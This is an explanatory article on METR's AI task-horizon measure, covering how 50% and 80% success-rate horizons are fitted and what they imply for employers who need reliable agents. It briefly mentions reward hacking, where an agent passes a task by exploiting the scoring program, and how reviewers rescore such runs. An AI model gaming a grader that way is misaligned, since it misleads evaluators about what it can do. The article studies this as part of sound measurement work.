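# Success rates in AI task-horizon estimates and the reliability that paid work demands

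## What is a task horizon, and why does it come with a success rate?

A task horizon is the length of task at which an AI agent has a stated chance of success, measured by the time a skilled person needs for the task. An AI agent is a language model connected to software (a "scaffold") that lets it run commands, edit files and act on the results. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, developed the measure and calls it the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed using human time to compare models released years apart on one scale, because models quickly reach the top of any one benchmark and scores on different benchmarks can't be compared.

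A task horizon is defined with a success rate because agents' success falls off gradually as tasks get longer. OpenAI's model o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, yet it also solved several tasks that take people more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a web page that republishes the figures, describes a model's horizon as the longest task it can complete, which would more than double o3's number.

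### How METR measures it

METR starts by timing people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the agent will get. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts (the nth root of the product of n times). A single very slow attempt affects this less than it would affect an ordinary average. For the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues collected over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. They had no timings for 21 tasks and used researchers' estimates instead.

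On the longer tasks, only 286 of the 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR leaves the failures out of its time estimates. One of the paper's main authors defended this choice in a note for METR on the limits of the measure, arguing that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, and found that counting the failed attempts raises the agents' horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

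Next the agent attempts each task several times, starting fresh each time. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task. METR now uses six, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results. Each run is recorded as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. For tasks that yield a score, METR sets a passing threshold meant to represent human performance. For most of these tasks, the threshold is the target that the human testers were also trying to reach. For a set of eight-hour machine learning tasks, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Success therefore means doing about as well as a competent person, as judged by a program. Human reviewers then check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where an agent gets a pass by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work.

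Finally, METR plots each agent's success against the logarithm of the time humans need for each task, so that going from one minute to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest. The 50% horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar problems, so that no one kind of problem dominates the result.

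### The curve and the conversion formula

With t for the human time of a task and p for the agent's chance of success on it, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit produces two numbers for each agent. One is h, the 50% horizon. When the task length t equals h, t/h is 1 and the success rate p is one half for any β. The other is β, the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, meaning the number of successes per failure, equal (h/t)^β. With a slope of 1, each doubling of the task's length halves the odds.

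To find the horizon at some other rate, solve the same equation for t. Since 1/p = 1 + (t/h)^β, it follows that (t/h)^β = (1 − p)/p, and so

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 1 hour, because (1 − p)/p is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, when p is 80%. This result depends heavily on the slope. The table gives the predicted success rates of three agents that all have a 4-hour 50% horizon.

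| Human time of the task | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1 | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| 2 hours | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 41% | 33% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 20% | 6% |

These agents are identical on METR's headline measure, but their 80% horizons are 15 minutes, 1 hour and 2 hours. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of roughly 0.8 to 1.

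The formula relies on the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by fitting a more flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Longer tasks in that range are hardly any harder for an AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Human time is also a poor guide to success in that range, and strict success rates push horizons down into it. For example, the formula gives an agent with a 4-hour 50% horizon and a slope of 1 a 90% horizon of 27 minutes.

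### What the tasks are

The first suite, Time Horizon 1.0, had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven eight-hour research engineering problems in machine learning. METR wrote the other 66 for the suite and calls them software atomic actions. They are single steps that take one to 30 seconds, and METR included them because the oldest models could do nothing longer. In one three-second task, the agent must identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task involves a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In one eight-hour task, the agent must speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of about 30 without breaking any of its functions.

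Time Horizon 1.1 followed in January 2026. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, mostly by adding HCAST tasks that had since passed its quality checks. It also changed or dropped tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents fail too few of the tasks to locate the point where their success rate drops to 50%. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

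In November 2026 METR added a different kind of task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on work relevant to automating AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, METR estimates that the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and many are more open-ended. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A program cannot decide what counts as success on work like this, so the success rate depends on who judges the work and how strictly.

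### Why 50 percent

METR took the idea from the statistics of human testing, where the standard way to place a person on a difficulty scale is to find the question they have an even chance of answering correctly. Using 50 percent also has a more practical advantage. At that rate the term (1 − p)/p in the conversion formula equals 1, so the slope drops out and the horizon is just h. At any other rate, an error in the slope becomes an error in the horizon. If the true slope in the example above is 0.8 instead of 1, the 50% horizon stays at 4 hours, but the 80% horizon falls from 60 minutes to about 42.

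The slope is also the less reliable of the two estimates, because a curve with only two parameters cannot fit high and low success rates separately. In his note on the measure's limits, the main author points out that, oddly, an agent that improves on tasks it seldom solves can end up with a shorter 80% horizon as a result. He describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought, a check on the main result. METR publishes no 99% horizon because that would take far more tasks, and better ones, than it has.

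Horizon estimates are rough even at a 50 percent success rate. METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, which cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent (METR, 2026).

METR accepted that because it cared most about the trend. The trend is usually summarized by its doubling time, which is how long the best horizon takes to double as new models come out. METR estimates it by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fitting a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for models from 2019 to early 2025. Over that period, the 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. For models since 2024,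 METR's figure on the newer suite is 89 days. A one-hour horizon would grow to eight hours in about 20 months at the first pace and about nine months at the second.

Doubling times are much more robust than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, they changed by less than 10 percent under every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times, within the range the data allow, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times also hardly depend on the chosen success rate. If the slope stays the same from one model to the next, the 80% horizon is a constant fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double equally fast. Kwa and colleagues did find nearly the same doubling time for the 80% horizon, 204 days. A researcher who wants to know how fast agents are improving can therefore use the 50% horizon about as well as the 80% horizon.

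### Two misreadings

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, not by how long an agent runs. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. METR treats a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them. In its long tasks, each step depends on what came before, as in debugging a complicated system.

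The second misreading is that an agent with an eight-hour 50% horizon can take over half of somebody's job. The human times come from people who are new to the task, and someone who knows the project is much faster. When Kwa and colleagues tested a few software changes from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. If that ratio held elsewhere, a two-hour horizon would cover only 7 to 24 minutes of an experienced employee's work. The tasks are also nearly all software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's follow-up work found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for jobs that require an agent to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR found that agents do worse under those conditions.

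Even if a job consisted entirely of tasks like METR's, an agent with a 50 percent success rate would not save half the labor. Someone has to find and fix the wrong results, and an agent that fails half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so that each fix takes longer. According to the note, some tasks are not worth automating below a success rate of 98 percent, because mistakes in them are costly and hard to spot. Others may be worth automating at a much lower rate. METR's 50 percent was never meant to show what rate a task requires. An employer has to know what success rate makes a given task worth handing to an agent, after paying for errors, retries and checking, and how long a task agents can complete at that rate.

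## How much shorter is the horizon at 80 percent than at 50 percent?

For most leading models since early 2025, METR's 80% horizon is between four and ten times shorter than its 50% horizon. METR estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 12 hours, and an 80% chance of completing tasks that take about 70 minutes. METR publishes no horizons for success rates above 80%, so its 80% horizons are the closest figures available to an employer who needs better than even odds. METR calculates both horizons from one fitted curve, and the gap between them depends heavily on how it fits that curve.

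The table gives METR's figures for some of the leading models. Models that METR ran on both versions of its task suite appear twice. The ratio is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon.

| Model | Release | Task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 1.0 | 56 min | 15 min | 3.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 1.1 | 1 h | 10 min | 6.0 |
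| o3 | Apr 2025 | 1.0 | 1 h 34 min | 21 min | 4.5 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 1.1 | 2 h 1 min | 24 min | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 1.0 | 2 h 18 min | 27 min | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 1.1 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 1.0 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 1.1 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min | 7.2 |
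| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 1.1 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 2026 | 1.1 | 6 h 30 min | 47 min | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mar 2026 | 1.1 | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 1.1 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Apr 2026 | 1.1 | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 |

Most of the figures for models from before March 2026 predate METR's correction that month, which would narrow their ratios somewhat. The figures for Opus 4.6 include the correction.

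Kwa and colleagues found in early 2025 that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, and this roughly held until that autumn. The ratio then rose to about 10 for Opus 4.6, but fell again with the next models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% horizon is half of Opus 4.6's, but its 80% horizon is longer, so which one looks more capable depends on the success rate chosen. Mythos Preview's ratio is unknown because its 50% horizon is known only to be at least 16 hours.

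The individual ratios are also very uncertain. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Even if METR knew that the 80% horizon was exactly 70 minutes, that interval would allow any ratio from about 4 to 57.

### Two numbers describe the whole curve

METR calculates the 80% horizon from the 50% horizon and the slope, so results on long tasks can change it even if results on short tasks stay the same.

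Suppose an agent succeeds on two thirds of two-hour tasks and one third of eight-hour tasks. The curve through those two points has a slope of 1, a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour. If the next version does equally well on the two-hour tasks but solves half of the eight-hour ones, its curve has a slope of 0.5 and a 50% horizon of 8 hours. Its 80% horizon falls to 30 minutes, even though it does at least as well as the old version at both lengths.

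The reverse happens when METR's reviewers catch an agent cheating. If the second version's extra passes on eight-hour tasks came from exploiting the scoring program, the reviewers would rescore them as failures. That would cut the 50% horizon from 8 hours to 4 and raise the 80% horizon from 30 minutes to an hour.

Something like this may explain METR's first result for Claude Opus 4.5. On the older suite, its 50% horizon was twice GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* concluded that Opus 4.5 mainly excels at longer tasks. But on the newer suite its 80% horizon is 42 minutes, compared with 32 for GPT-5, so the apparent lack of progress at 80% was partly due to the particular 170 tasks in the older suite.

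Failures on very easy tasks distort the curve even more. METR chooses the curve that makes the agent's actual results most probable, which penalizes each failure by the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9 percent success carries ten times the penalty of one where it predicts 50 percent. Agents do occasionally fail trivial tasks, and these large penalties make the fitted curve flatter. A flatter curve crosses 80 percent at a shorter task length and, for the strongest models, crosses 50 percent at a longer one.

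To see how much this matters, METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The altered agent's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though it is strictly better than the real agent. The ratio between the two horizons dropped from 10 to less than 5. Results on tasks between 15 minutes and 30 hours did not change, so about half of the ratio for Opus 4.6 depended on how it did on tasks that a person finishes in under 15 minutes.

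Failures on short tasks matter to employers, because an agent that sometimes fails a five-minute task is less reliable than one that never does. But a curve with only two parameters can't describe both an agent's occasional failures on easy tasks and the point at which tasks become too hard for it. If the occasional failures happen at about the same low rate whatever the length of the task, a curve that accounts for them with a shallow slope will understate success on tasks of about an hour.

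### What the March 2026 correction changed

METR's mistake also involved slopes. Its software fitted each curve with a penalty equal to the square of the slope, a standard technique for keeping estimates from going to extremes. The penalty made every curve flatter than the data warranted. METR removed its effect on March 3, 2026, by increasing the weight of the data relative to the penalty 10,000-fold.

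The flatter curves had lowered the 80% horizons of nearly all models. They had also lowered the 50% horizons of weak models, but raised those of strong models and barely changed those in between. METR first published a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes for Opus 4.6. The correction changed these to 11 hours 59 minutes and 1 hour 10 minutes, which reduced the ratio between them from about 14 to about 10. So part of the widening between the two horizons in METR's figures over the winter of 2025–26 came from its software.

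### How much of the remaining gap is real?

After fixing the mistake, METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. Some allowed for a small chance of failure even on the easiest task, and some gave less weight to individual surprising results. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100 percent, both of which narrow the gap.

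METR then tested how well each fit predicts new results by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and checking the predictions against the omitted family. The fit that gave every model the same slope predicted best. The ratio depends only on the slope, so this fit also gives every model the same ratio. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply that the ratio is about 5, with a 50% horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 35 minutes.

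Nguyen and Fithian reached the same conclusion using results for 26 models. The common slope did better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy. This doesn't prove that all models have the same slope, because each model attempts only about 230 tasks, and a real but modest difference between two models could be too small to improve predictions. Still, one model's unusually wide or narrow ratio is weak evidence that it differs from the others. If all models do share a slope, whichever of two models has the longer 50% horizon also has the longer 80% horizon, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Opus 4.6 at 80% is noise.

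Errors in the human times are another reason to think that the published ratios are too wide. By METR's estimate, 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The guesses matter most for long tasks. According to METR's January 2026 announcement of the newer suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have human timings. If METR lists a four-hour task at one hour, an agent's failure on it looks like a failure on short work. Errors in both directions weaken the measured relation between length and success, which flattens the curve.

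METR can't remove the errors in its task lengths, so it added more random error, refitted the curve many times, and recorded how the horizons changed as the error grew. It then extended that trend back to estimate the horizons at zero error. For Opus 4.6 this gave a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 6. Three other types of curve gave ratios between 5 and 5.5 after the same adjustment. When METR repeated the exercise without the tasks whose text is public, the four ratios were between 4.4 and 5.3.

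METR warns against relying on these numbers because extending a trend beyond the data is always risky. The adjusted ratios also aren't directly comparable with the 2025 range, which Kwa and colleagues reported without such adjustments. Still, the common slope and the correction for timing errors are quite different methods, and both reduce the most extreme ratio on the newer suite from 10 to 5 or 6. For the best models, about a fifth of the 50% horizon is a better guess for the 80% horizon than a tenth.

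### Horizons between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian's refit, in which difficulty hardly rises between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, matters a good deal for 80% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Opus 4 all have 80% horizons in that range on both suites, as does GPT-5 on the older suite.

Where the success rate falls slowly with task length, a small change in that rate moves the horizon a lot. Suppose an agent has an estimated 80% horizon of 27 minutes, but its success rate on tasks of that length is actually 78 percent. With an ordinary slope of 0.8, its 80% horizon would be about 23 minutes. If the slope in this range were a tenth as steep, the horizon would be about 6 minutes. METR attempts each task only a handful of times, and it can't measure success rates to within two percentage points.

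Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 10 minutes is therefore little evidence of what it can do on 10-minute tasks in particular. On the refitted curve, its success rate is much the same on 3-minute tasks as on 25-minute ones. The ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons is also imprecise. Its 50% horizon is one hour, so the ratio would be 30 if the 80% horizon fell at the short end of the flat stretch and 2 if it fell at the long end. The 2025 finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons rests partly on models like this one.

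Nguyen and Fithian also tested whether their curve gives better 80% horizons on tasks left out of the fit. To suit an 80% success rate, their test penalizes overestimates more heavily, with 0.8 points for each failure on a task shorter than the estimated horizon and 0.2 points for each success on a longer one. Averaged over success rates from 75% to 85%, their fits scored better than the straight line with a common slope under every task weighting they tried. The improvement came mostly from models with 50% horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual models, including the strongest, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

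The flat stretch therefore casts most doubt on the 80% horizons from 2024 and 2025. The leading models have since moved past it, and the three latest in the table have 80% horizons of 54 minutes, 90 minutes and about three hours. Many of METR's tasks take between one and several hours, so the 80% horizon of a model like Mythos Preview is now easier to locate than its 50% horizon, which lies among the longest tasks, of which there are few. METR can still estimate Mythos Preview's 80% horizon but can give only a minimum for its 50% horizon.

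### Does the 80% horizon double as fast?

The 50 percent and 80 percent horizons doubled at almost the same pace in the 2025 paper. Kwa and colleagues fitted a separate slope for each model, so the method did not force the two trends to agree.

METR's January 2026 announcement gives doubling times for the 50% horizon only. For models since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days on the newer task suite and 165 days on the older one. The change of tasks thus shortened the measured doubling time by about a fifth, mainly because the newer suite lowered the horizon estimates for versions of GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5.

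By a rough calculation from the table, the 50% horizon on the newer suite grew twelvefold in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon grew sevenfold. The 50% horizon therefore doubled every 3.3 months and the 80% horizon every 4.3 months. Measured to Mythos Preview, released two months later, the 80% horizon grew nearly nineteenfold, doubling every 3.3 months, and the 50% horizon grew at least sixteenfold, doubling every 3.5 months or faster. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the starting value of 10 minutes lies in the flat stretch. If the older suite's 15 minutes is used instead, the 80% horizon doubled every 3.9 months. The data since 2025 are consistent with equal growth at both success rates and don't show a lasting slowdown at 80 percent.

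The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues does not settle the question for longer work. According to Newsroom America, METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, and the original chart showed horizons doubling every four months. If slopes have stayed about the same, the 80 percent horizon is growing at that pace too. But the new tasks are much longer, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why difficulty should keep rising with human time at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If it rises more slowly, the slope will be shallower and the 80 percent horizon will fall further behind the 50 percent horizon.

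The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, objects that a 50 percent bar does not measure reliable performance. METR's answer to this kind of complaint is that the trends at 50 and 80 percent are very similar, and that it expects a similar trend at still higher rates. The evidence mostly supports METR on how fast horizons grow, up to 80 percent. But Marcus has a point about how long a task an agent can do reliably today, because an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent could have an 80 percent horizon anywhere from about one hour to three. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses 80 percent as the bar for its own horizons on cyber tasks.

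In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of agents. He argues that between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He attributes the difference to the messiness of real work, since METR's tasks have to be ones that a program can mark as right or wrong. Four months is a short period for judging a trend. The stricter success rate is probably not the cause of the slower growth, because METR's own 80% horizons grew about as fast as its 50% horizons over the previous year. The kind of work OpenAI's staff gave the agents is a more likely cause.

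## Does 80 percent mean failing one attempt in five, or one task in five?

It can mean either. A horizon's success rate is an average over many tasks of about the same length, so it doesn't show how the failures are spread. Suppose that agents A and B both pass 80 percent of attempts at one-hour tasks. Agent A solves four fifths of the tasks every time and never solves the rest. Agent B can solve all of them, but fails one attempt in five at random. METR's method would give both agents the same 80% horizon, but an employer would have to use them differently. Running agent A again on a task it has failed is useless, but one trial of each task shows which work to leave to people. Running agent B again usually fixes a failure, but it still has a one in five chance of failing a task it has passed before.

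Real agents fall between these extremes. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to its 50 percent horizon. GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of these tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50 percent success rate at this length therefore came mostly from differences between tasks. If it succeeded half the time on each mixed task, its repeatability across all the tasks, meaning the chance of solving a task again after solving it once, was 83 percent. If each run were an independent coin flip, that figure would be 50 percent.

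### How often runs of the same task agree

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern throughout METR's data. In 83 percent of cases, all of an AI's runs on a task had the same result. They compared this with a simple statistical model, which assumes that the chance of success depends only on how long the task takes a human and that every run is independent. It predicts agreement in about 60 percent of cases. The prediction is that high because many tasks are so short or so long for a given AI that its runs would nearly always agree. Actual agreement was about 23 points higher because tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for a particular AI.

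Runs could also agree for reasons unrelated to the task. If METR launches six runs together and a server breaks, all six fail. Zhao (2026) looked for this effect in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* and found that runs launched at about the same time agreed no more often than runs launched in separate batches. But the test is weak. In simulations with a modest extra correlation of 0.1 within batches, it detected the correlation at most 13 percent of the time.

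Six runs of one task are therefore much less informative than runs of six different tasks. Statisticians measure the agreement between runs of the same task with an intraclass correlation, which is 0 if runs are independent and 1 if each task is either always solved or never solved. In the GPT-5 example it is two thirds. Six runs with that correlation give METR about as much information about the average success rate as 1.4 independent runs. To measure a horizon more precisely, METR needs more tasks, because extra runs of the ones it already has add little.

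Six runs are also too few to prove that an agent always or never solves a task. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on a task would pass all six runs about half the time, and one with a 5 percent chance would fail all six about three times in four. GPT-5 probably fails some of its "always" tasks occasionally.

### Succeeding on every run

Researchers who care about repeatability often report pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves on all of k runs. The measure comes from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent must follow a company's rules while changing orders and bookings. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites the τ-bench result for GPT-4o on retail tasks, where the model succeeded on 61 percent of single runs but solved only 25 percent of the tasks on all eight runs.

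GPT-4o failed three quarters of the tasks at least once in eight tries, which is a problem for a company that wants to leave the agent alone with customers. But it succeeded all eight times on the other quarter, compared with the 2 percent expected if every try had an independent 61 percent chance of success. GPT-4o could therefore do some of the tasks quite dependably, though the 61 percent average doesn't show which ones.

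The same measure can also give a horizon, the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding on all k runs. *The reliability gap*, an October 2026 preprint by Merlet Echavarría, calculates this for four runs using METR's data. Zhao reports that the four-run horizon was on average 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon on METR's older task suite and 2.39 times shorter on the newer one. At these ratios, an agent with an ordinary 50% horizon of four hours would have a four-run horizon of about 1 hour 40 minutes.

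This is a much smaller drop than independent runs would produce. Four independent runs have an even chance of all succeeding when each succeeds 84% of the time. With a slope of 1, the conversion formula makes the 84% horizon 5.3 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and a shallower slope widens the gap. If a model solved each task either always or never, the four-run horizon would be no shorter. Merlet Echavarría's ratios fall between these cases, as METR's description of GPT-5 would suggest. Zhao uses repeated runs to estimate whether the risk of failing rises as a task goes on.

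At a slope of 1, an agent succeeds on about 70 percent of single runs at its four-run horizon, the task length at which it solves half of the tasks four times out of four. An employer should therefore not treat the four-run horizon as a substitute for the 80% horizon.

### What a retry is worth

If failures were random, an employer who could recognize a correct result could get a high success rate from a mediocre agent by running it several times. With an error-free checker, an agent that has an independent 50 percent chance of success on each run would solve 75 percent of tasks within two runs and 94 percent within four.

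In the GPT-5 pattern, a second run can only help on the mixed third. After n runs, the share of tasks solved is

1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

The share of tasks solved at least once is 50 percent after one run, 58 percent after two and 65 percent after four. It never exceeds 67 percent, because the agent can't solve a third of the tasks however often it retries. A task that fails on the first run is more likely to be one of these, so a retry succeeds only one time in six.

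The 67 percent ceiling holds only if the tasks the agent "never" solves are impossible for it. The appendix to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a formula for a smoother case, in which the agent's success rates on different tasks follow a beta distribution, a smooth curve between 0 and 1. If the average is 50 percent and the correlation between runs is two thirds, as in the GPT-5 example, most tasks have a success rate near 0 or near 1, but few are strictly impossible. Six runs per task would then show 31 percent of tasks always solved, 31 percent never solved and 37 percent mixed. METR's description fits this version about as well as it fits exact thirds. The table compares the share of tasks solved under each assumption.

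| Runs allowed | Exact thirds | Smooth spread | Independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| 4 | 65% | 65% | 94% |
| 8 | 67% | 71% | 99.6% |
| 16 | 67% | 76% | over 99.9% |

The smooth version has no ceiling, but it hardly helps an employer. The agent needs about 15 runs to solve as many tasks as two runs would if their outcomes were independent. Cutting the remaining failures in half takes roughly 16 times as many runs. The two versions are nearly the same for the first four runs, the ones most employers would consider.

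Retries help a little more on shorter tasks, where the agent starts from a higher rate. If the correlation is still two thirds at a length where the agent succeeds on 80 percent of single runs, the smooth version gives 85 percent after two runs and 89 percent after four. Independent runs would give 96 and 99.8 percent. Nobody has shown that the correlation stays the same at every length, so these figures are only a guide. They suggest that retrying is a poor way to get from 80 percent to the high nineties, even before counting what each retry costs.

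### Typical tasks and average tasks

Differences between tasks of the same length also complicate the 80% horizon. Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) refits METR's results with an item-response model, which test designers use to score exams whose questions differ in difficulty. The model estimates an ability for each AI and a difficulty for each task. Like METR's curve, it ties difficulty to how long a task takes humans, but it adds a random amount for each task because two one-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Moss estimates that a sizable share of METR's tasks are as hard for AI models as typical tasks 22 times as long.

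The tasks that Khanal and colleagues wrote show how this can happen. Some document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight actions from an agent, such as reading a file or running a command. Software tasks that take a person just as long need 15 to 25.

When tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean two things, which Moss calls the typical and marginal horizons. The typical horizon is the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which the agent's average success rate across easy and hard tasks of that length is 80%.

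Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance of success on a typical one-hour task, or odds of four to one. Half of all one-hour tasks are easier, with odds eight times better, and half are harder, with odds eight times worse. The agent succeeds on 97 percent of the easy tasks and 33 percent of the hard ones, an average of only 65 percent. The gains on easy tasks can't offset the losses on hard ones because a success rate of 80 percent can rise by only 20 points. To bring the average up to 80 percent, the odds on a typical task must be about three times better. If the odds are inversely proportional to task length (a slope of 1), that means tasks about a third as long. At 50 percent the gains and losses cancel out, so the horizon for a typical task is the same as the horizon for the average across tasks.

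Moss estimated that the typical horizon at 80 percent success is roughly ten times the marginal one, and the gap is even larger in some of his examples. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, his typical 80 percent horizon is 21 minutes and his marginal one is 0.8 minutes, while METR's published figure is 15 minutes. For the leading models of early 2026, he found a marginal horizon of about six minutes. He thought this sounded short but was willing to believe it, since agents often need a few rounds of correction to get a result just right.

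An employer needs to know the marginal horizon, because a company that hands over a stream of one-hour tasks gets hard ones along with easy ones and pays for every failure. The typical horizon describes tasks of average difficulty, and nobody can tell beforehand which tasks those are.

Moss first claimed that METR publishes something close to the typical horizon and so overstates what agents can do at 80 percent by about a factor of ten. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's 2025 paper, replied under the post that METR's figure is closer to the marginal horizon. METR fits its curve to every run on every task of a given length, so hard tasks already lower the curve. Moss accepted that METR's figure was not the typical horizon but doubted that it was quite the marginal one.

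The remaining disagreement is about how much the tasks really vary. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, built a similar model and agreed that the marginal horizon is the right one to use. But his 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were several times shorter. Barry suspects the difference comes from tasks for which METR has only a guess at the human time. Moss treats a bad guess as a real difference in difficulty, which makes tasks look more varied than they are and shortens the marginal horizon, whereas Barry calculated his horizons from tasks that people had completed. His explanation is plausible, given how rough METR's guesses are, but he offered it after only a quick look at Moss's code. For now, METR's published 80% horizon is a reasonable middle estimate for an employer with a varied supply of tasks.

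An employer who has the same task done repeatedly cares less about the average over tasks than about the agent's success rate on that one task, and a few trials are quite informative about it. In the GPT-5 pattern, an agent that has solved a task once has an 83 percent chance of solving it again. After three straight successes, the chance is 94 percent. A company could build up a list of tasks an agent does dependably, even if they are much longer than its 80% horizon. But work seldom repeats exactly, and the agent may do worse when a request is worded differently or the company changes its software.

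### What reliability researchers measure

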